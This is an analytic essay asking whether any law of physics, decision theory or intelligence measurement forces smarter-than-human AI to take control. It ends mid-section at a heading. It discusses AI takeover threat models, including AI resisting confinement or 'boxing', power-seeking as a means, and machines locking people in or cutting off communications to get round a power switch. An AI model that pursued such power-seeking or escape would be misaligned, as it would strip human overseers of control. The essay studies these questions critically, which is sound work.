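# Must the more intelligent dominate? Whether any law forces smarter-than-human AI to overpower people

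## The claim, its history and its terms

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most arguments that a takeover is likely rest on the claim that AI systems will become more intelligent than people and that the more intelligent party ends up in control. Proponents note that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and they attribute this to differences in the brain. Critics answer that this is at most a pattern, and that no law of nature makes the more intelligent party overpower the other.

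The strength of this criticism depends on what each side means by a law. If the more intelligent party must dominate, then building an AI system smarter than people settles who will be in charge, and neither careful design nor good politics can change that. If the more intelligent party only tends to dominate, the outcome also depends on who controls the weapons and the electricity supply, how wide the gap in intelligence is, and whether the smarter party wants control at all.

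Intelligence is best defined here as the ability to find ways to achieve one's goals across many kinds of problem. It does not include resources a person starts with, such as money, allies or an official position. Dominance is the ability to decide what happens to others even when they resist. A jailer dominates a prisoner in this sense, but a doctor does not dominate patients who take her advice, even if she is much more intelligent than they are.

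### What a strict law looks like

Conservation of energy is the standard example of a strict law, meaning a regularity without exceptions. The total energy of an isolated system stays the same. A one-kilogram stone held ten metres above the ground has about 98 joules of potential energy. Without air resistance, all of that would become energy of motion by the time the stone landed, and $mgh = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ gives a landing speed of about 14 metres a second. In practice the stone lands a little slower, but the law still holds because the air has taken up the difference as heat.

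Most physicists trust the law of conservation of energy so much that they take an apparent exception as a sign that they have overlooked something. In early measurements of beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron, some energy seemed to go missing. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the law, but Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying the energy away. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

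Conservation of energy also follows from a theorem that Emmy Noether proved in a 1918 paper, which shows that each continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. For energy, the symmetry is that the same experiment obeys the same laws today and tomorrow. Physicists describe a system by a function $L$, the Lagrangian, which in simple cases is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and the equations of motion then give $dE/dt = -\partial L/\partial t$. If $L$ does not depend explicitly on time, the right-hand side is zero and the energy $E$ is constant. An expanding universe lacks this symmetry over very large distances, where cosmologists have no general conserved total energy, but this exception does not matter at the scale of a laboratory or a war.

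A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting it, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out all such machines. If a law of dominance had the same standing, anyone who knew which of two parties was more intelligent could name the winner of any struggle between them without asking about numbers, weapons, warning time or luck. A single clear case of the less intelligent party winning would disprove the law.

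A tendency is weaker than a law. It is a regularity that holds more often than not, or only when other things are equal. Smokers, for example, tend to die younger than non-smokers, and a smoker who lives to ninety-five neither refutes this nor requires new science to explain. A tendency can be strong enough to guide life-and-death decisions, but it does not determine what happens in any single case.

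Other statements are true by definition. No bachelor is ever married, but only because "bachelor" means an unmarried man, and we can't learn from the statement how many bachelors there are, if any. Such truths are easy to mistake for strict laws because neither kind has exceptions, and at least one argument for AI takeover depends on this mistake.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The more intelligent must dominate" can mean any of three things. The motive claim is that a sufficiently intelligent agent must come to want power over others. The contest claim is that the more intelligent side must win a conflict. The selection claim is that competition must hand control to the more intelligent, regardless of what anyone wants. For example, a shop whose rivals let software set their prices may have to do the same or close, though neither the shopkeeper nor the software seeks power.

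Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others, though people often use it as if it did. A modern chess program beats every human grandmaster but has no goals beyond the game, so its record is evidence about a very narrow kind of contest, not about motives. Many people of ordinary intelligence crave power, which shows that the craving does not require high intelligence but leaves open whether high intelligence causes it. And if a firm hands its decisions to software because the software is cheaper, that does not show who would win a fight between people and software.

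For an AI system to seize power, it would have to both try and win, so both the motive claim and the contest claim would have to be true. If only the motive claim were true, ambitious machines would try and lose, and if only the contest claim were true, machines that could win would never try. Gradual displacement doesn't require either claim, but it depends on selection, and facts about chess or the temperament of chimpanzees have little bearing on selection.

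### From Turing to LeCun

The expectation that smarter machines will dominate people is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, voiced it in a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951): "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He had just argued that machine thinking, once begun, would soon outstrip human powers, that the machines would not die, and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. The last two advantages are separate from intelligence, so his argument does not rest on intelligence alone. He described no struggle and no wish for power. In a BBC talk broadcast in May 1951, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, though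 he thought the species would still feel humbled. Turing was making a forecast, and historians still disagree about how far he was joking.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism that later writers adopted. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966) later defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build better ones and would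 leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A writer for Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso and ignore the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso makes sense only if a machine can be both ultraintelligent and docile, so Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, did not hold the motive claim as a law.

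The best-known recent version of this claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In December 2024 he said that he struggled to find examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and could cite only a baby controlling its mother. Two readers' letters to the Guardian, published as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), added coronaviruses, which regulate human behaviour with no intelligence at all, and slavery and political oppression, which succeed whatever the difference in intelligence between the two sides. Burt's example of slavery is the better one, because a slaveholder controls what happens to enslaved people against their resistance, whereas a virus disrupts people's lives without steering them towards any end. Slaveholders were plainly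 not always more intelligent than the people they enslaved.

Hinton said that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and he gave an exception himself, so his remark describes a tendency rather than a strict law. He has also argued that among competing AI systems, the one that can grab the most resources will become the smartest. In this selection argument, resources lead to intelligence rather than the other way around.

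The denials are just as specific. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known one twice. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) traced the wish to dominate to human evolution and denied that it was "an inevitable feature of intelligent systems". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, he wrote that there is "no law of complex systems" by which intelligent agents must turn into ruthless megalomaniacs. This denies only the motive claim, since an agent might win every conflict it enters without being a megalomaniac. Pinker addresses the contest claim elsewhere in the chapter, where he predicts that an AI system with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated by building its processors and its robots. That is a separate prediction, and the absence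 of a law of complex systems does not support it.

In a 2023 tweet, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denied both that intelligence brings a desire to dominate and that it wins contests for power, without separating the two claims. "Equating intelligence with dominance is the main fallacy of the whole debate," he wrote, citing as evidence that the smartest humans neither dominate the rest nor especially want to. Their lack of desire is evidence about motives, but their failure to dominate shows little about how they would fare in a struggle for power if most of them stay out of it. LeCun pictures a future like that of a leader whose staff are smarter than the leader and content to serve, but this example shows only that such an arrangement can exist. Pinker and LeCun have a strong case against a strict law that intelligence leads to dominance. They have shown much less against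 a tendency, which can be dangerous even if it has exceptions, as drunk driving is.

### Control by definition

One way to argue that the more intelligent must dominate is to build dominance into the definition of intelligence. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, posted in July 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, does this openly. It traces "intelligence" to the Latin *inter* and *legere*, to choose between, and argues that the word still refers to whatever allows an agent to choose what happens, and to keep choosing it despite barriers, problems and active opposition. Its main example is living things. A body decays if left alone, so an organism that stays alive is constantly choosing one outcome against a world that tends towards another. The post concludes directly from this definition that to build something more intelligent than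 all humans is to build something that decides what happens even if all humans oppose it. It says "that is what the concept means" and that the argument needs no further steps.

The etymology is weak support, since *legere* also meant to gather and to read, and the Romans used the compound verb for understanding. If we accept the definition anyway, any more intelligent AI system could overrule humanity, but this is true only by definition. A general who defined the stronger army as the one that wins could likewise say that the stronger army always wins, but he couldn't tell which army was stronger before the battle.

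The whole question has moved to whether anyone will build a thing that fits the description, and the author half grants this: "You are supposing that you actually build" it. What AI companies build and measure is skill at finding solutions to problems. To get from there to intelligence in the post's sense, one has to show that enough of that skill will let a system prevail over human opposition, which is the contest claim over again and needs evidence of its own. The author's remarks on present systems show how far apart the two senses lie. Large language models, the post says, "aren't intelligent", so that making better ones is probably fine. On that usage a system could outdo people at mathematics, programming and persuasion and still not count as more intelligent than they are, so long as they could switch it off. (The post has a second argument, from rating gaps in competitive games,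 which does not depend on the word at all.)

Pinker's case needs the same caution. He defines intelligence as the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal, and he observes that the goal is then extraneous to the intelligence. This is true by his definition, but it shows only that the word's meaning does not include a desire for power. Intelligence and the pursuit of power could still go together in practice. The thesis of instrumental convergence is an argument that they would, because agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as power.

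The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described an exchange that shows the trouble with the broad definition. Asked what intelligence was, he answered that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel came to think that the questioner was right and that he had defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under a narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. If intelligence is defined broadly enough to guarantee control, it simply means control, so investigating whether intelligence leads to power requires a narrower definition.

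Intelligence is still linked to power on the narrow reading. It can contribute strongly to success without being the deciding factor, and people who reach the top of politics have also had ambition, charm and an appetite for risk. One reply to Patel, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the heading *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, compares groups rather than individuals. On this view, communities with more collective intelligence, and physical opportunities to use it, will generally get their way at the expense of others. The claim is more believable because it describes a tendency that holds other things being equal.

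### Can intelligence be put in numbers?

A strict law that the more intelligent dominate would need a measure of intelligence, as conservation of energy has joules. Psychologists and computer scientists have not settled on one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examined six candidates (IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, efficiency of learning, and prediction) and found that no definition proposed so far is widely accepted. Chen's own proposal starts from prediction but adds the ability to benefit from what one predicts, because prediction alone does not explain how intelligence is connected with behaviour and benefit.

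*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most careful attempt at a single numerical measure of intelligence for people, animals and machines. Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions and summarized what they had in common as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is close to Patel's first answer, but it does not imply that Stalin was a genius, because an agent in their framework is only a rule that picks the next action based on everything observed so far. Money, armies and political office are part of the environment. Measuring Stalin's intelligence would therefore require testing him in many other environments, in most of which he would have no secret police.

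Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with each extra bit. An agent's intelligence is therefore its expected reward added up over all these environments, with simpler ones counting more. The definition is exact, but no one can calculate the figure exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input.

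A sum of this kind does not determine which agent does better in a given environment. For example, a toy world could have two environments, a guessing game that takes 1 bit to describe and a bargaining game that takes 3 bits, and two agents with the following rewards.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bargaining game | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.475 | 0.35 |

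Agent A is the more intelligent by this measure, but anyone who has to bargain would still rather be Agent B. A real example is the 1997 chess match between the champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless without human help. Kasparov was competent at far more things, but he lost the match, which was played under the ordinary rules.

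Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note a bright player has worked this out and says yes, and the questioner shoots him. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live. Suppose that at a second table the thirteenth yes earns ten dollars like the others. The two tables look alike until the thirteenth answer, so no player, however intelligent, can have a strategy that is best at both. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Across all computable environments, every strategy is Pareto optimal, which means that no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. So if a clever agent outdoes a dull one in one environment, the dull one does better in some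 other.

In this formal setting, it is a theorem that greater intelligence does not bring success in every environment. The theorem's practical importance is limited, because it covers every environment a computer could simulate, including many as perverse as the table with the gun, and people seldom meet such environments. Legg and Hutter sensibly conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, not in succeeding every time. On that view, greater intelligence has a tendency to bring success, quite possibly a strong one.

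The measure is also a poor guide to who would win a conflict. In a conflict between two agents, each is part of the other's environment, and an environment that contains a sophisticated opponent takes many bits to describe. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. A 1,000-bit environment has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. Two agents could therefore have nearly identical scores even if one of them won every serious conflict between them.

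Even the ranking of agents depends on the reference computer. If a different computer took 1 bit to describe the bargaining game and 3 to describe the guessing game, the weights would swap. Agent A would then score 0.2125 and Agent B 0.4625, making B the more intelligent, though neither had changed its behaviour. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left-hand button, one can choose a reference computer that gives the most weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. With suitable choices of this kind, the button-presser scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be as intelligent as possible, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Switching from joules to calories multiplies every figure by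 the same number, so it never changes which of two figures is larger. Intelligence has no unit with this property, and a law stated in terms of intelligence would have the same problem.

### Tooby's "iron law"

One argument against a law of dominance rests on another proposed law. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, held that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He was referring to the specialised programs that he believed make up the human mind, such as those for spatial relations, reading emotional expressions and avoiding contagion. Each takes shortcuts that suit its own domain and mislead elsewhere. If this were a strict law, the idea of an agent more intelligent than people at everything would be incoherent, and the claim that such an agent must dominate would fail too. Pinker, who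 calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", holds a similar view.

Tooby doesn't identify a quantity that the trade-off conserves or derive the trade-off from anything more basic. He also writes that bundling several such programs together, with some means of deciding which to use when, expands the region of collective competence and shrinks the region of collective idiocy, though it never eliminates it. So the trade-off, where it holds, applies to single programs and not to minds assembled from them. His further conclusion, that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to be discovered, looks less secure now than in 2015, since large language models learn translation, programming and a good deal of mathematics from one training procedure. It is still reasonable to expect any mind to have weak spots somewhere. But by Tooby's account human minds have them too, and an opponent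 would still have to find the machine's weak spots and be in a position to use them.

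## Physics: what the laws of nature permit and forbid

Physicists would be the most likely to have found a strict law favouring the more intelligent, but no quantity called intelligence appears in the accepted equations of mechanics, electromagnetism or thermodynamics. A few scientists have proposed further principles that would connect those equations with intelligence or competitive success. In the most ambitious of these, the pursuit of control is more basic than intelligence.

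### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Freer made that proposal in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They started from the ordinary entropic force, which physicists accept. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling crumples them. Entropy is a logarithmic measure of how many arrangements are available, so the band behaves as if a force were drawing it towards higher entropy.

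Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with possible futures. They considered every path a system might take from its present state over a period $\tau$, and defined the causal path entropy as

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

Here $X$ stands for the present state $x(0)$, $x(t)$ is one path leading from it, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the integral runs over all the paths. If a state leads to $n$ equally likely paths, its entropy is $k_B \ln n$, so a state with eight open futures scores three times as high as a state with two. The causal entropic force at the present state $X_0$ is then

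$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_X$ points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the push.

They applied this force to the moving parts of four simulated systems. A particle in a box went to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there, since an upright pole can easily move to any other angle. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing a third disc stuck inside. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string in sync and brought an object within reach. Nobody had programmed these goals. The effects appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon $\tau$ long enough. For the pole, $\tau$ had to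 exceed the time it needs to swing through half a circle.

The paper offers this as a "potentially general" thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. In public, Wissner-Gross went further, calling it "a grand unified theory of intelligence" in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). In a November 2013 talk on the formula, *A new equation for intelligence*, he compared it to $E = mc^2$, according to Amara's transcript. He also argued that the usual story of a robot revolt, in which machines become intelligent and then power-hungry, has the order reversed. In his view "the urge to take control of all possible futures" comes first, and intelligence may emerge from it. He told io9, in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, that AI systems might be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning that they would by nature resist confinement.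 In an early experiment, a simulated agent on a pogo stick had bounced in a pattern that broke the simulation, and he likened this to an AI trying to escape.

If all this were correct, the motive claim would be close to a law of physics. But the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the New Yorker that the physics was made up, because real particles do not obviously behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball reported their criticism and partly answered it in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), noting that physicists have long learned from exploring what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule. He thought the paper was sober and interesting, but that the promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company was over the top.

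Ball's defence is fair to the paper, but it concedes that the paper only shows what would follow if the rule held, not that the rule holds in nature. Wissner-Gross and Freer put the force into the simulation themselves, and io9 describes it as "an artificial pressure" on model universes. A programmer could just as easily reverse the sign of $T_c$, and the particle would then head for places with fewer futures. Neither program would show how a real disc moves on a real table. By contrast, anyone can measure the force in a rubber band with a spring balance.

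The paper also describes how an agent could follow the rule in practice, by learning a model of its world, using the model to sample possible futures, and acting on the result. This is planning, and an agent that can do it already has a good deal of intelligence, which came from design or evolution. The rule therefore describes an aim one could give an agent, but thermodynamics doesn't supply that aim.

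The mathematics may also be faulty. In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) split time into short steps. In each step the system moves predictably and also receives a random kick, so the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties in the kicks. If the kicks are equally strong everywhere, as in the published examples, that sum is the same from every starting point, just as ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible results wherever in a room one stands. The gradient is therefore zero and there is no force. Elastic walls don't change this, because a bounce only produces a mirror image of the path without the wall. Kappen allowed that variables hidden from the observer might make the formula work for the tool and cooperation puzzles. If he is right, the published formula still cannot account for the two simplest results, the particle and the pole.

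Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, apply the idea without a new force by treating it as a statement about our ignorance of what an agent will do later. Suppose eight animals choose between two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to only one, and nobody knows which door is which. If an observer considers every final option equally likely for each animal, their formula gives a probability of about 17% that all eight take the same door. With independent coin tosses, it would be under 1%. The observer can therefore predict that the animals will tend to stay together, even though no force pushes them together. Mann and Garnett suggest that evolution produced social habits that tend to maximise entropy, and they don't think the animals are trying to do so.

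Most later researchers have treated keeping options open as a goal that a designer may choose. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares three such goals. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. The maximum occupancy principle rewards variety in an agent's future actions and states, though Kiefer notes that a negative weight can produce an agent that reduces entropy instead. Active inference combines curiosity with a preference for certain observations, such as those that go with staying alive. Different goals led to different behavior in simulations of agents that had to find food. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) found that maximum-occupancy agents roamed widely when they had plenty of energy and headed for food when they ran low, while empowerment agents, which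 planned five steps ahead, explored only nearby. Twelve years after the original paper, *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) still described the link between causal path entropy and intelligence as something researchers had "suggested".

Even if the causal entropic force were confirmed, it would not determine who wins a conflict. Wissner-Gross and Freer treat an agent's strength, $T_c$, and its foresight, $\tau$, as separate parameters, and they have no theorem that the agent with more foresight beats the one with more strength. Keeping one's own options open also doesn't always mean taking options away from others. Wissner-Gross said that cooperation should emerge wherever it opens up more futures than competition does.

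### Maximum power and the spread of entropy

An older candidate comes from the mathematician Alfred Lotka, who argued in 1922 that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy and put it to use, as long as there is unused energy to capture. The ecologist Howard Odum developed this into the maximum power principle, under which the systems that prevail are those that take in and use energy at the greatest useful rate. Odum thought it should be counted among the laws of thermodynamics.

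One of his illustrations comes from ordinary electrical engineering. A battery with voltage $V$ and internal resistance $r$ delivers to a device of resistance $R$ the power

$$P = \frac{V^2 R}{(R+r)^2}.$$

This is greatest when $R = r$. With 12 volts and an internal resistance of 1 ohm, a 1-ohm device receives 36 watts, and the battery wastes another 36 inside itself. A 3-ohm device receives only 27 watts, but the battery wastes just 9. The formula is exact, but it doesn't determine which device is connected, and an engineer who wants the charge to last will choose the 3-ohm one. In nature, too, whether high power or efficiency works better depends on the circumstances. In a desert, a slow-growing cactus outlasts faster-growing plants. The principle is at best a tendency that natural selection produces under some conditions.

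The maximum power principle also concerns power in watts, not power over others. Plants and algae capture several times as much energy from sunlight as all human industry uses, yet they cannot stop people from clearing a forest. Deriving the dominance of the intelligent from the principle would require showing that intelligence brings more energy and that more energy brings control. Both are often true of human societies, but neither follows from the principle.

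A popular argument appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Its proponents claim that living things use up concentrated energy faster than dead matter does, and that intelligent beings use it up faster still, so physics favours life and then intelligence. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, have popularised a version of this argument. Kiefer mentions a related scholarly argument that nature favours the complex structures of life because they speed up the dissipation of energy around them.

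The second law gives the direction of change but not its speed. A sealed can of petrol can stand in a garage for years, though burning it would produce entropy far more quickly. Some scientists have proposed that systems out of equilibrium also maximise entropy production, and others that they minimise it. According to *Deriving the Forces of Nonequilibria from Two Laws* (2024), any principle based on entropy production alone "will fail in general". Even if a law did favour fast dissipation, intelligence would be an odd way to achieve it, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a ring on a gas cooker gives off perhaps a hundred times as much heat.

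### Landauer's limit and a brain the size of a factory

The laws that physicists do accept limit what any agent can do, however intelligent it is. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified one such limit in 1961. Erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat. To see why, picture a single gas molecule in a box, which stores a bit by being in the left half or the right half. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left whichever side it started on. This halves the number of places where it can be, which lowers its entropy by $k_B \ln 2$, and by the second law the surroundings must gain at least that much. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. A refrigerated computer in a warm room doesn't escape the limit, because the refrigerator uses up what the computer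 saves. A computer that never erased anything could escape it in principle, but nobody has yet built a practical one.

The thermodynamic limit entered the debate about AI takeover through a dispute over how much more efficient than the human brain a computer could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long predicted that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the limit, partly because neurons must pump thousands of ions to reset themselves after each signal. If so, an AI system could improve on the brain enormously without using more energy. The graphics-chip programmer Jacob Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that a synapse performs something like a multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that evolution has brought living cells close to the best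 that physics allows. He concluded that an AI system could not rewrite itself into something vastly more efficient within days, nor build tiny robots much more efficient than bacteria.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, answered that a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory". Even if Cannell is entirely right and no machine can think more efficiently than a brain, a one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as fifty million brains use. Fifty million is a hundred times larger than the inefficiency the two men were arguing about. A large machine need not be slow, either. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and need more than a millisecond to cross a brain, while a signal in an optical fibre crosses a 300-metre building in about one and a half millionths of a second. Another participant compared birds with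 jet aircraft. A bird may use fewer calories per mile, but a jet flies faster and carries more.

More electrical power does not automatically mean more intelligence, and someone has to build the factory and keep it supplied. Cannell's point therefore still counts somewhat against the scenario in which an AI system becomes overwhelmingly capable within hours on the hardware it already has. It counts little against a slower rise, and Cannell doesn't claim otherwise. He accepts that machines can surpass people, expects power-seeking AI systems to use covert strategies, and thinks that if AI ends humanity it will probably be by "gradually out-competing us economically". The limit on energy per bit applies equally to brains and computers, so how many bits each can process depends on the energy available to it, and at present people own the power stations.

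### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Physics also limits foresight. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and so could predict the future with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to show that no agent in our universe could come close to this. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Every measurement has some error, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty even with perfect instruments.

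If the error at the start is $\delta_0$ and it doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is $\delta_0\, 2^{t/d}$. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens at the prediction horizon

$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right).$$

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, that today's temperature is known to within 0.1 degrees, and that an error of 3.2 degrees makes the forecast worthless. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Heninger and Johnson give about the same limit for real weather simulations, after which historical averages do better. If the initial measurement were a thousand times more precise, the forecast would last about twenty days longer, because 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. Gaining another twenty days would take a further thousandfold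 improvement, or a million times the original precision. For real weather, the gains would be even smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors on the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors on the scale of a continent, so ever finer measurements add less and less.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos limits what a superintelligence could do to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though Heninger and Johnson consider it an open question whether whole brains do. If whole brains do, parts of human behaviour are unpredictable to any observer, which makes precise long-term manipulation harder.

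Several readers replied under the post that success seldom requires prediction of this kind. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build roofs that keep out the rain whenever it comes. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. A person who wants to win over a crowd doesn't need to know what each listener will be thinking next week. An AI system asked for a plan could likewise choose one that doesn't depend on anything unpredictable.

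Steering also requires much less information than forecasting. If errors double every two days, someone who measures and corrects the system every two days only has to undo one doubling at a time. For simple unstable systems, control engineers have proved that the controller needs about one bit of information per doubling, however long the task lasts. One reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer because a tiny push has large effects later, which is true for an agent that knows the system's state very precisely and is the only one pushing. Another reader pointed out that other agents who react more quickly can notice and correct a disturbance with much less intelligence than the first agent needed to plan it. They can also base their decisions on random numbers that the first agent can neither foresee nor influence. So the first agent has to keep observing the system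 and intervening.

Chaos therefore rules out omniscience and any takeover plan that depends on forecasting millions of people's reactions over many months. An AI could still revise its plan as events unfold. Human generals and investors face the same limit on prediction, and some still succeed much more often than others.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

How many different actions does a controller need? The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby answered this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with his law of requisite variety, which is a theorem of control theory. Suppose that a system can suffer $V_D$ different disturbances and that a regulator has $V_R$ different responses. Suppose also that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of different outcomes, $V_O$, cannot be smaller than

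$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}.$$

A gardener, for example, wants to keep a greenhouse at 15 degrees when the night outside may be at 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees. A heater that can add 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees can always do this. If the heater can only be off or add 10 degrees, the gardener can at best limit the greenhouse to two temperatures, 10 and 15 degrees.

| Outside | Inside, with four settings | Inside, with two settings | Inside, with no heater |
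|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15° | 10° | 0° |
| 5° | 15° | 15° | 5° |
| 10° | 15° | 10° | 10° |
| 15° | 15° | 15° | 15° |

With four disturbances and two settings there must be at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes, and no amount of intelligence will let the gardener get down to one. Intelligence helps in choosing the right setting for the night, but it can't add settings to the heater. (It may help the gardener to invent a better heater, which takes time and materials.)

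People sometimes cite Ashby's law of requisite variety as proof that humans cannot control a machine more capable than they are. An AI system that can act in a million different ways does have more variety than a supervisor who can only approve or reject, but the law also limits a machine that tries to manage humanity. If eight billion people each face one yes-or-no choice, there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible combinations, and the machine would need as many different responses to cancel the effect of each one separately. It could store all eight billion choices in a gigabyte, but to act on each of them it would need equipment that reaches every person.

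This holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes, and both sides can break that condition. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which makes many different blows and bites almost harmless without the tortoise doing anything clever. A switch that cuts the power to a computer works in a similar way, because a machine can't carry out any of its plans without electricity, however many it has. This requires that people can reach the switch and that no copy is running elsewhere. A machine could likewise lock people in or cut off their communications so that it didn't have to respond to each of their choices. A regulator can also ignore whatever doesn't matter to it, as governments do with most of what their citizens say and eat.

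The number of ways each side can respond depends largely on what it controls. An AI system with access to power stations and bank accounts can respond in far more ways than an equally intelligent one that can only send text to a single reader.

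## Decision theory: must an intelligent agent seek power?

No law of physics makes an intelligent agent seek control, but it might still have a reason to. If so, we should find that reason in decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given its desires and beliefs. Power-seeking would be a strict law only if every sufficiently intelligent agent had to want power over others, whatever else it wanted.

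Pinker and LeCun trace the wish to dominate to evolution instead. In the human brain, Pinker writes, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". An engineer who builds a reasoning machine can leave those goals out. In his 2023 tweet, LeCun wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. Male orangutans fight each other over females, so the contrast is less clear than he makes it. But wolves share the drive with chimpanzees, so it doesn't require high intelligence. An agent without this drive could still seek power if power helped it get something else.

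### Power as a means

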